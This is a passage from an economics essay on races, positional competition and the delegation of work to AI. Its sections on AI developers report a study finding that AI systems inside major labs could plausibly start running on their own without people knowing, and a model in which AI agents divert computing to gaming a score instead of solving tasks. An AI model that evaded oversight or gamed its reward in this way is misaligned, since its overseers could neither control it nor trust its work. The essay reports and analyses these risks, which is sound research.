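|---|---|---|
| **First firm stays out** | 0, 0 | −10, −5.5 |
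| **First firm builds** | −5.5, −10 | −7.75, −7.75 |

If the second firm is certain to build, the first bears the same risk of disaster either way, so it builds for the chance of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point, that a catastrophe both players would share doesn't affect either player's decision. But if the second firm stays out, the first prefers to stay out too. Like the armies that feared invasion in the previous section, it acts only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same, which here means a chance above 71 percent. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. They argue that states face one over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and could escape it if each could verify that the others were holding back.

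Armstrong and colleagues find that extra competitors usually increase the danger, but Polborn (2025), in an earlier model of his own, finds that they make everyone less reckless. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player determines which levels are stable.

A company that is behind can also move faster without adding any danger until it catches up with the leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which the danger depends only on how far the most advanced company has gone beyond what safety research can handle. The follower always races. When the danger is high enough, the leader races up to a certain point and then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up.

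Whether companies want to slow down together depends on how much they would earn by racing. Suppose two equally advanced companies would each see profits grow by 6 percent a year if both raced and by 2 percent if both kept to the pace of safety research. If going faster than that brings a constant risk of disaster, the formulas in Fudenberg and Koh's model imply that slowing down is more profitable only when the risk exceeds 4 percent a year. At 3 percent, both would rather race, because they count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else.

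In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to pace frontier development in this way, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. Such calls may be sincere, but Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms can also gain from rules that free them all from pressure to cut safety.

A follower may even prefer to wait rather than take a desperate gamble. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release AI too early, especially when their systems are technically similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

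### Whether leads last

A lead of a few weeks hardly justifies a large risk, though a permanent lead might. AI companies change places every month on the leaderboards that rank their models, according to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). This is what we would expect if relative gains cancel out, but leaderboards mostly compare released models, and a company may have a larger lead in models it uses only internally. Fudenberg and Koh show that such hidden progress makes a pause harder to sustain, because a company can build a lead before its rival can respond.

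Arbel and Tokson argue that competition in AI has no endpoint and that developers gradually lose their leads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train their own models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

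Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing know-how that rivals can't copy from a paper. Leads in AI have some of the same protection, since training the best models takes huge numbers of chips.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models how a lead could become permanent. Better AI spreads further through the economy, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Copying by rivals narrows the lead, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose a leader is 10 units ahead and these advantages add 20 percent of the gap each year. If copying removes 50 percent of the gap each year, less than 2 units remain after five years, but if it removes only 10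 percent, the gap grows to 16.

Thousands of simulations with different assumptions produced lasting dominance in some cases and not in others, so Sytsma concludes that it is possible but not inevitable. AI that rapidly improves itself would be enough to produce lasting dominance, but it isn't required. A follower gains much more from acting while the gap is small than from trying to stop a leader later, so a company or country that has just fallen behind has a reason to hurry.

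The two arguments conflict less than their titles suggest. Arbel and Tokson describe how leads have eroded so far, while Sytsma describes conditions in which they would stop eroding. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI would create a lasting lead, because returns to research usually diminish and rivals could begin the same process soon afterwards. Their reasoning is weaker if progress becomes so fast that a delay of a few months is decisive.

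Sytsma's model also assumes that the AI works reliably and stays under control. If that assumption is false, a lead could compound and still be worth nothing to the leader. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Other cities' hurry isn't evidence that the horses are safe.

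### When AI does the research

AI companies now delegate much of their own research to AI, including work on the next generation of systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, has been studying how much this speeds up the research, including in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. In a July note, METR (2026) considered an eightfold increase in code among researchers who had previously spent half their time coding. A standard economic formula raises the increase to the power of coding's share of the work, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. If AI mostly speeds up less important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would be lower still if AI writes longer code to do the same job.

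If every company doubles its speed in this way, none gains a lead. Safety researchers and governments then have half as long to prepare for each new system, unless AI speeds up their work equally.

Delegation could also weaken oversight more here than in most other cases. People can't read everything the AI systems produce, so they rely on samples, automated tests and other AI systems, which may miss the same mistakes. Researchers who stop doing the work themselves may become worse at judging it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study which concluded that AI systems in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own on a small scale without people knowing.

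A hidden fault in an AI system can also spread if the system helps to train its successor and the successor helps to check the next one. Each delegation may then make the earlier ones harder to reverse. The first section noted that leaders who give up control in small steps fall into a trap only if their losses compound. Losses could plausibly compound this way in AI research, but METR's estimates measure speed and don't test for compounding.

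Outsiders have trouble judging these risks from a company's own reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey about how people used the model.

### Have laggards been shown to be less careful?

There are good theoretical reasons to expect AI developers who are behind to take more risk, but the evidence from fund managers is mixed, and the laboratory race gives only weak support. METR's work on Anthropic doesn't provide stronger evidence, because Anthropic's delegation may have nothing to do with fear of losing. Any company has reason to use a tool that speeds up its work, whether it is ahead or behind.

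Comparing leaders with laggards would not settle the question either. A company that is behind often has less money and fewer staff, so it might test its models less even if it were just as cautious as the leader. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are in it.

A better test would follow the same companies as their ranks change, measuring how long each one tests a model before release and how much AI-written code a person reviews. If the tournament arithmetic is right, both measures should fall at a company that drops behind and hold steady or rise at the new leader. If Armstrong and colleagues' model of known capabilities is more accurate, both companies should become less careful whenever the gap between them narrows.

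## Firms in product markets: when customers keep the gain

When two kitchen builders both use AI to cut their costs, competition may force them to lower their prices until neither earns more than before. The gain then goes to their customers, who pay less for their kitchens. This is the most serious objection to the cancellation argument, because most firms have customers who could benefit in this way. Pass-through is the economists' term for the fraction of a fall in producers' costs that reaches customers as lower prices.

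### Two firms and a fall in costs

In a model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838, rival firms choose how much to produce, and the price is whatever sells the total. Suppose the keenest customer would pay 12 more than a unit costs to make, and each unit on sale lowers the price by 1. If two firms produce *x* and *y*, the first earns

*x*(12 − *x* − *y*),

which is highest when *x* is half of 12 − *y*. The same holds for the second firm, so each produces 4, sells at 4 above cost and earns 16. Customers gain too, because most of them would have paid more than the price. This gain, called consumer surplus, is half the square of total output here, or 32.

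Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a unit by 3:

| Who adopts AI | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Only the first | 36 | 9 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

A firm that adopts alone gains 20, but it keeps only 9 once its rival also adopts, so 55 percent of the gain disappears. The price has then fallen by 2, and customers are 18 better off.

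If each adopter also suffers a fixed oversight loss *L*, both firms adopt whenever *L* is below 16. If *L* is between 9 and 16, adoption leaves both worse off than before. With a loss of 12, each firm's profit falls from 16 to 13. The firms face the same prisoner's dilemma as the builders, but here customers gain 18 while the firms together lose 6. An agreement between the firms to avoid AI would help them at their customers' expense.

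In this model, when all *n* firms cut their costs, they pass on *n*/(*n* + 1) of the saving to customers. A monopolist passes on half, two firms pass on two-thirds, and ten pass on 91 percent. AI could also increase the number of rivals. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) explains that AI can let smaller teams enter a market and help customers compare offers, though large firms may keep the best data and computing.

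Customers can even receive the whole saving. In Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, customers live along a street with a shop at each end, and they dislike walking. Suppose there are 12 customers, each buys one unit, and walking the whole street is as unwelcome as paying 6. Each shop then charges 6 above cost, serves 6 customers and earns 36. If AI cuts one shop's costs by 3, that shop lowers its price by 2 and earns 49, while the other lowers its price by 1 and earns 25. Once both have AI, each charges 3 less than at the start and earns 36 again. Customers save 36 in total, while the shops gain nothing and bear any oversight loss themselves. Car insurance is roughly like this, since drivers don't buy more policies when the price falls.

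### Firms that want their rivals to lose

Rivalry that is ruinous in a contest can benefit customers in a product market. Suppose both of Cournot's firms have a relative-payoff weight *λ* of 1, so that each counts its rival's loss as fully as its own gain. An extra unit lowers the price that both firms receive. When they sell equal amounts, the lower price hurts them equally, so it doesn't deter either from producing more, and both expand output until the price equals the cost. The firms earn no profit with or without AI, but AI raises consumer surplus from 72 to 112.5.

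By contrast, in Tullock's lottery with a prize of 100, two rivals with the same weight would each spend 50 instead of 25. Together they would use up the entire prize, and there are no customers to benefit from the spending.

Customers benefit only while both firms survive. If the price war bankrupts one of them, the other can charge a monopoly price, 7.5 above its new, lower cost. This price is higher than what the two firms charged before they had AI, and consumer surplus drops to about 28.

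Firms can behave this aggressively even if their owners care only about profit. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, analysed owners who hand decisions to managers with a different goal, which economists call strategic delegation. Suppose one of Cournot's owners publicly promises a manager a bonus of 3 for every unit sold, and lowers the manager's salary to match. The manager treats each unit as though it cost 3 less and produces 6 units. The rival cuts its output to 3 because the price is lower. The owner's profit rises from 16 to 18, and the rival's falls to 9.

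If both owners offer a bonus of 3, each firm produces 5 and earns only 10. The price is then the same as when both firms adopted AI, so customers gain just as much, although production costs have not fallen. If each owner instead chooses the best bonus against the other's, both settle on 2.4 and earn about 11.5.

An AI system could take the manager's place. The rival cuts its output only if it knows the manager's instructions and believes that the owner won't override them. Giving up control is then itself an advantage, because it makes the threat of high output more believable.

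### Evidence on prices and margins

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers as lower prices. He studied firms that developed new technology, but firms that buy the same AI tools as their rivals seem even less likely to keep the gain.

Some large customers are already demanding a share of their suppliers' savings from AI. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that the accounting firm KPMG told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings or risk losing the work. The Hans India's *KPMG Pushes Auditor for Lower Fees* reports a resulting fee cut of 14 percent. KPMG is an unusually well-informed customer because it sells audits itself and knows what AI can do in one.

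Indian companies that run computer systems for foreign clients face similar demands. Clients want steep price cuts, and the companies increasingly charge for results instead of hours worked, according to Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026). Some clients reopen their contracts before they expire, as Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*. The bank Nomura expects AI-driven price cuts to reduce these companies' revenue by 3 to 4 percent in the financial year ending in March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Competitive pricing and pay rises have also squeezed their profit margins, according to ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026).

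These reports show that prices are falling, but calculating pass-through also requires knowing how far costs have fallen. Grant Thornton's 14 percent reduction could be all of its savings or a small part of them.

Prices of top-quality services may rise instead. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the largest US law firms grew 13 percent in 2025, although their billable hours hardly increased. They suggest that AI improves cheaper firms, which then attract the most price-sensitive work. Suppose five of a leading firm's clients would pay up to $1,000 an hour and the other five only up to $600. Ignoring its costs, the firm earns the most by charging all ten $600. If a cheaper firm with AI takes the five price-sensitive clients, the leading firm earns the most by charging the remaining five $1,000. Those clients may have forbidden AI on their most important cases, where mistakes are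 expensive and quality is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues caution that work was already moving to cheaper firms before generative AI, so AI may not explain much of the rise in revenue.

Firooz, Leduc and Liu compared nearly 90 US industries in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026). They used the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills as a sign of AI adoption. In industries where that share grew by one standard deviation more, markups (the ratio of sales to the direct cost of goods sold) grew by about 5 percent more between 2010 and 2018 and about 4 percent more between 2019 and 2025.

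Customers can gain even when markups rise. Suppose a unit in Cournot's example originally costs 10 and sells for 14. If AI lowers the cost to 7, the price falls to 12, so customers pay less even though the markup rises from 40 to 71 percent. Measured markups can also rise if firms replace workers whose pay counts as a direct cost with software they record elsewhere in their accounts. Firooz and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison can't show that AI caused the change.

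Evidence on profits is weaker. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, rated large American companies' use of AI from their annual reports. Only the companies that had built AI deeply into their business, 11 percent of the total in 2025, had higher profit margins. About two-thirds of these were technology companies, whose margins may be high for other reasons. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) found that AI products had a weaker and less consistent effect on profit margins than on productivity, and no significant effect on the margins of small firms.

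### Why a profit survey can't settle the question

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. In the survey, 80 percent of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The 37 percent figure was about the same as the year before, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had risen from 38 to 44 percent.

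Competition could explain the gap if firms all became more productive and passed the savings on to customers. But workers may also have overestimated how much time they saved, or spent it on work that earned their employer nothing. Profits alone can't distinguish the two explanations, since the two shops on the street earn 36 each in either case. Election results have the same limitation when both parties use AI.

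The answers also depend on what people compare their profits with. After both shops have adopted AI, one owner could correctly say that it added nothing, since profits are the same as before, while the other could correctly say that it added 11, because a shop without it would now earn only 25.

Revenue per employee can also fail to reflect productivity gains when prices fall. Yu and colleagues found no link between this measure and AI use, but if each worker produces 10 percent more and the price falls by 9 percent, revenue per employee hardly changes. A better study would record the prices, costs and quality of the same products before and after firms adopt AI.

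### Oversight that customers can't see

Lower prices help customers only if the product is as good as before, and customers seldom know how carefully a firm checked an AI system's work. Suppose each unit made with AI in Cournot's example has a hidden fault that later costs its buyer 2. Customers see only the lower price and buy 10 units. The faults cost them 20, which reduces their surplus to 30, compared with 32 before AI.

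If customers could see the fault, they would pay 2 less for each unit. The firms would still adopt AI because it saves them 3, but they would have to lower the price further. Customers would buy about 8.7 units and have a surplus of nearly 38. If the fault cost buyers 4, the firms would adopt AI only if the fault were hidden, and customers' surplus would then fall to 10. Competition lowers the price in all these cases, but it penalises poor oversight only when customers can see the fault.

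Market prices can restrain AI systems in another way, even if customers notice nothing. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that give AI agents computing capacity to use as they choose. Each agent values its firm's profit, but also a score the owner doesn't care about, such as credit for passing a test without solving the problem. It diverts capacity to the score until it values the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit as much as the resulting gain in score.

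If all the agents divert more computing from useful work, firms produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable, so the agents move some capacity back. Pinter calls this price discipline.

This discipline works because diverted capacity immediately reduces the firm's profit. It wouldn't restore a missing check that customers can't see, because leaving out that check may cost the firm nothing for years.

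Pinter also finds that price discipline weakens when diversion endangers everyone. In the model, diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of every firm's output. No single firm can change that chance much, so none takes its own contribution into account. The danger also makes future profits less certain but leaves the agents' scores unchanged, so the agents divert even more. In one example where the disaster would destroy 99 percent of output, the same economy can settle with either 3 or 87 percent of its AI capacity diverted.

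To see which outcome is more realistic, Pinter asked four language models for plausible inputs. Under their central answers, agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity, and the yearly chance of a disaster would be between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. But Pinter points out that the low diversion came largely from the models' guesses. In two of the 36 scenarios they produced, the chance of disaster was above two-thirds.

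Firms in the model can also pay to verify their agents' work. Pinter shows that everyone would be better off if all firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification. A firm that did so alone would pay the full cost of making the disaster less likely but share the benefit with every other firm.

### Petrol prices set by algorithms

Delegation can also raise prices. Fershtman and Judd found that it does so when firms choose prices instead of quantities, because owners then want managers who charge more. Suppose one shop on Hotelling's street has software set its price, and tells it to act as though each unit cost 3 more than it does. The shop charges 8 above its true cost, and its rival responds by charging 7 above cost. The shop loses one customer to the rival, but its profit rises from 36 to 40, and the rival's rises to 49. If both shops use such software, they charge 9 above cost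 and earn 54 each, and each customer pays 3 more than if neither shop had used it.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines whether prices rose at German petrol stations that adopted AI pricing software, which became widely available there in 2017. Stations don't announce that they use it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more price changes each day or quicker responses to rivals. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test.

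Because stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise the results. Adoption raised a station's margin by about 15 percent on average, but stations without local competitors saw no significant rise. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted, and then by almost 40 percent. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues put the rise in two-station areas at 28 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

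After all the stations in an area had adopted pricing software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Matching cuts quickly can keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents and earn €100. One cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts 500 litres of the other's business. It earns €120 a day until the other responds. If the other takes a week to notice, the cut may be worthwhile. If the other's software matches it within minutes, both stations earn €80, so neither has a reason to cut.

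The cancellation argument works in reverse for the petrol stations. A station that adopted the pricing software alone gained little or nothing from its local market. The gain appeared only once its rivals had adopted it too, and drivers paid for it. According to the software's developers, most users let it set prices without human intervention, so oversight was also lost, though the station owners had no reason to regret that.

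The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and don't know whether local rivals used the same supplier. German law requires stations to publish their prices, which makes it unusually easy for software to monitor rivals. Markets where prices are private may behave differently.

Clark and Ershov explain that competition law in most countries forbids companies to agree on prices but allows each of them to adopt software that learns to keep prices high. They suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets to find those that punish every price cut.

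### Weighing the customers' gain

In the Cournot example, AI is worth 36 before any oversight loss. Customers get 18 and each firm gets 9. On Hotelling's street, AI is also worth 36, but customers get all of it. Delegation is worthwhile in either market if the total oversight loss is below 36, whoever bears it.

Firms pass this test if they bear the whole loss themselves. Both of Cournot's firms adopt AI only if each loses less than 16, or 32 in total, and both shops adopt it only if each loses less than 11. So competition may leave these firms worse off, but it doesn't lead them to accept a loss greater than everyone's combined gain. The loss can exceed that gain when part of it falls on customers who can't see it or on people outside the market. For example, if each of Cournot's firms loses 5 and customers lose 30 from hidden faults, both firms still adopt AI and come out ahead, but the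 total loss is 40.

In auditing, losses to outsiders can easily escape notice. Balakrishnan (2026) reports that Grant Thornton responded to the demand for lower fees by saying that good audits depend heavily on expert human judgment. Suppose a company's audit fee falls from £1 million to £860,000 because AI does more of the work. If the auditor's staff also check less, and the chance of missing a £100 million fraud rises by more than 0.14 percentage points, the expected loss exceeds the £140,000 saving. The company keeps the saving, but much of the loss would fall on investors and lenders who relied on the audit.

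## Which sectors are most positional

An accounting firm bidding for an audit resembles the two kitchen builders, but its client may keep much of the savings from AI. Competition between firms therefore doesn't by itself show how positional their work is. Seven questions can help determine this, and outsiders can check the answer to each.

| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| Is the prize fixed in size? | Whether seats, places or budgets increase when everyone performs better |
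| Does reward depend on rank or on level? | Whether people earn more when they improve exactly as much as their rivals |
| How soon do rivals copy? | How many months pass before half of them have the same tool |
| How decisive is a small lead? | How often the slightly better entry wins |
| Do leads compound? | Whether this year's leaders are further ahead next year |
| Do customers or the public gain from the effort? | Whether prices fall or quality rises once most rivals have adopted |
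| Who bears the oversight loss? | Who pays when an unchecked mistake comes to light |

A prize can depend on rank without being fixed in size. If a company pays its best salesperson 1 percent of all sales, only one person wins, but the prize grows when everyone sells more. Passing a driving test, by contrast, depends on how well a person drives and not on rank, because everyone who reaches the standard passes.

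The first firm to delegate keeps its gains for longer when rivals are slower to copy it. In the first section's example of two builders, a builder who delegates alone gains £3,000 a month, but once both delegate, each loses £2,000 a month. If the rival follows after six months, the first builder has gained £18,000 and loses it over the next nine months. If the rival takes three years, the first builder has gained £108,000, which takes another four and a half years to lose.

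### Comparing one adopter with two

Let *A* be what a competitor gains by adopting alone, and *B* what each gains when all adopt, both before subtracting any oversight loss. The positional share is then

(*A* − *B*) / *A*.

For Cournot's two firms in the previous section, *A* is 20 and *B* is 9, so the share is 55 percent. Real profit figures usually have the oversight loss already subtracted, which makes the formula's result too high. The builders' gains after that loss are 3 and −2, which would make the share 167 percent. Adding the loss of 4 back to each gain gives 7 and 2, so the correct share is 71 percent.

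The result also depends on which outcome researchers measure. In wage arbitration, one side's win is the other's loss, so a tool that helped both sides equally would look 100 percent positional if researchers measured only win rates. To find new value, they have to measure something both sides can gain, such as lower fees or a quicker settlement.

An experiment could measure *A* and *B* by giving a tool to no firms in some towns, one firm in others and every firm in the rest. The study of German petrol stations approximated this without an experiment, because local rivals adopted pricing software at different times. Stations gained only when their local rivals had also adopted, so *B* was larger than *A* and the positional share was negative.

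### Separating stolen customers from shared knowledge

When one company does research, its rivals may lose customers to a better product, but other companies may learn something useful. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects by measuring how close American companies were to one another in technology and in products. For technology they compared the types of patent that two companies held, and for products they compared the industries in which the companies made their sales. A standard measure of closeness is

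Σ*a*ₖ*b*ₖ / √(Σ*a*ₖ² × Σ*b*ₖ²),

where *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the fractions of each company's patents, or sales, in category *k*. It is 1 for companies with the same mix and 0 for companies with nothing in common. Suppose a carmaker has half its patents in batteries and half in engines, while a phone maker has all of its patents in batteries. They score 0.71 for technology and 0 for products, so the carmaker can learn from the phone maker's research without losing any buyers to it.

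For each company, Bloom and colleagues added up other companies' research spending twice, once weighted by closeness in technology and once by closeness in products. They estimated how each total affected the company. To identify causal effects, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered research spending for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. An extra dollar of research returned about 21 percent to the company that spent it and 55 percent to society.

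*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with data to 2015 and estimated a private return of 13.6 percent and a social return of 57.7 percent. A company's market value rose when companies with similar technology did more research and fell when its product rivals did. Rivals' research hardly affected the company's productivity, which is consistent with it losing customers rather than becoming less efficient. The gain in market value from similar companies' research is less certain than the loss from rivals' research. When Lucking and colleagues used the tax changes to isolate cause, the estimated gain fell by two-thirds, while the estimated loss stayed about the same.

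The private return includes both new value and customers taken from rivals, so these returns are not positional shares. If 8 of the 13.6 points came from rivals, research would have a positional share of 59 percent, but society's return would still be more than four times the company's. So a government might reasonably subsidise work that is mostly positional for the firms doing it.

The same method could measure AI adoption instead of research. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) follows AI specialists who move between companies and finds productivity spillovers two to three times as large as those from traditional information technology. A full comparison would also need an estimate of how many customers companies lose when their rivals use AI.

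### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

A ban can reveal *B* by making every rival stop at once. US law prohibited cigarette advertising on television and radio after 1 January 1971 (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969 and Background Information*, 1973). Cigarette companies had spent $217 million on broadcast advertising in 1970, 69 percent of their advertising budget. In 1971 they more than doubled their spending on newspapers and magazines, but their total advertising spending still fell by 20 percent, from $315 million to $252 million, and they sold 2.4 percent more cigarettes than the year before.

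The companies therefore seem to have been paying to take smokers from one another. *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* (Iwasaki and Tremblay, 2009) reached this conclusion. For each year from 1963 to 2002, it compared the industry's mix of labour, materials, machinery and advertising with the cheapest mix that could have produced the same sales. It concluded that the best amount of broadcast advertising for the industry as a whole was zero, and that the inefficiency from using the wrong mix fell by about 89 percent after the ban. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (Gallet, 1999) also found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand.

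However, the ban also took anti-smoking messages off the air. Regulators had ruled in 1967 that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must give free time to opposing views, so they broadcast messages from groups such as the American Cancer Society. That duty ended with the advertisements. The political scientist Gideon Doron pointed out in 1979 that smoking, which had been declining, then began to increase. Cigarette sales per adult rose 3.6 percent between 1970 and 1973. The advertisements may have attracted new smokers while the messages put off a similar number. If so, Iwasaki and Tremblay underestimate how much the advertising did for the industry.

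Economists disagree about whether the companies profited. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the ban reduced competition and that profits rose. An earlier study of share prices also suggested that the companies benefited, but Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, found no gain. Bihari and Seldon (2006) estimate that the ban weakened the companies' power to keep prices above costs. Wooster and Gallet (2005) put the industry's losses at about $1.5 billion, but that figure covers all the government's anti-smoking policies between 1964 and 1971, not only the ban.

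The companies soon spent whatever they had saved. Their combined spending on advertising and promotion rose from $361 million in 1970 to $491 million in 1975, slightly less than inflation, and then to $639 million in 1976, well above inflation. Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, attributes 74 percent of the rebound to the dynamics of competition in the industry and 26 percent to learning. A ban on one use of AI, such as chatbots that canvass voters, might also save rivals money only until they found another way to compete.

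Economists could learn only *B* from a ban, even one that changed nothing else. To calculate the positional share, they would also need to know how much one company would have lost by going off the air while the others stayed on.

### What people value by comparison

Surveys measure how much people care about having more than others. For *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway surveyed 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. About half preferred earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Respondents cared most about their relative position when it came to attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least when it came to holiday time.

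We can learn little about firms from these answers. Holidays may be the least positional good to the people taking them, but two hotels competing for the same guests can take business from each other. A firm's positional share depends on where its extra income comes from, and its owners may not care about rank. The survey is more relevant to what people do with their pay, such as bidding for houses.

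### Grading the ten cases

The table below applies the seven questions to the ten cases. It combines the questions about fixed prizes and rank, and also those about copying and compounding leads. "Very high" means that at least 90 percent of a lone adopter's gain would probably disappear if everyone adopted, "high" means 60 to 90 percent, and "medium" means 30 to 60 percent. The last column rates the evidence for each grade.

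| Case | Fixed prize, awarded by rank? | Do rivals catch up? | Does a small lead decide? | Do others gain from the effort? | Who bears the oversight loss? | Positional share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in wage arbitration | Yes | Over years | Often | Hardly | Both sides, as fees | Very high | Strong, but not about AI |
| Sniping in high-frequency trading | Yes | Among a few leaders | Yes | No, investors pay | Firms and other traders | Very high | Strong |
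| Trees competing for light | Yes | Over generations | Partly | Hardly | The trees | Very high | Fairly strong |
| Election campaigns | Yes | Partly | In close races | Voters might | Mostly voters | Very high | Weak |
| Job applications | Mostly | Quickly | Partly | Employers may lose | Able applicants and employers | High | Moderate |
| Admissions and research grants | Yes | Quickly | Near the cut-off | Science might | Funders and the public | High | Weak |
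| Fraud and its prevention | No, but theft is a transfer | Quickly | Partly | Customers, from better defence | People wrongly blocked | High | Moderate |
| Armed forces | Mostly | Usually | Sometimes | Soldiers, perhaps civilians | Soldiers and civilians | High | Weak |
| AI developers | Partly | Within months so far | Disputed | Customers | Possibly everyone | Medium | Weak |
| Firms in product markets | No | Usually | Partly | Customers | Firms, or customers if faults are hidden | Medium | Moderate |

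Only the first two grades are based on direct measurements of how much rivals win from one another. The others are judgements, and the one for AI developers is the easiest to dispute. Someone who thinks the first company to build AGI will win everything would grade AI developers very high. Their medium grade is based on the assumption that they are more like other software companies, whose customers pay for better products even when every rival improves. Armed forces would also be graded very high if AI were useful only in battle and not for jobs such as carrying supplies.

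Product markets vary too much for a single grade. The positional share is 55 percent for firms in Cournot's model but 100 percent for shops in Hotelling's, where customers receive the whole gain. A high positional share is therefore wasteful only if nobody outside the contest receives what the rivals lose.

The grades also don't rank the cases by how much harm delegation could do. Wage arbitration is almost entirely positional but wastes little more than lawyers' fees. An army with a lower positional share could do far more harm by letting unchecked software choose targets.

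### Two kinds of work in one firm

A cigarette company makes cigarettes and also persuades smokers to switch brands. Iwasaki and Tremblay found that the industry used close to the right mix of labour, materials and machinery throughout, even while it spent far too much on broadcast advertising. A single rating of how positional the tobacco industry is would hide this difference between production and advertising.

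Suppose a manufacturer that adopts AI alone gains £6 million from cheaper production and £4 million from better advertising. Of these gains, £1 million from production and all £4 million from advertising come from rivals. The positional share is then 17 percent in production, 100 percent in advertising and 50 percent for the whole firm. If the oversight loss is £1 million in each department, every firm will use AI in both. Each then gains £4 million from production and loses £1 million on advertising, for a total gain of £3 million. A rule that kept AI out of advertising alone would raise each firm's gain to £4 million, provided the firms didn't find another way to spend the money, as the cigarette companies did.

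The same is true of other professions. A lawyer who drafts a clear lease helps both landlord and tenant, but a lawyer in wage arbitration mostly offsets the work of the opposing lawyer. The grades above therefore apply to individual tasks, not whole sectors.

### Which of these sectors use AI most

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. Census figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put it at about a quarter by December 2026, and above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the survey used to ask about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about any business function.

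Your AI Reference (2026) puts the information sector first in the spring figures, at 39.7 percent, followed by finance and insurance at 33.9 percent. The information sector includes broadcasters and telephone companies as well as computing and publishing, so these numbers don't imply a jump from 40 to 60 percent. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports from national data that professional services and education are also among the leaders, while construction, transport and farming lag. The two kitchen builders are therefore in one of the slower sectors.

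Litigation, advertising and securities trading are the clearest examples of highly positional work in sectors that adopt AI quickly. Election campaigns probably belong with them, given how often campaign professionals use AI. Official statistics count law firms and advertising agencies as professional services. The Census survey covers only businesses, so it has no figures for armies, job applicants or fraudsters.

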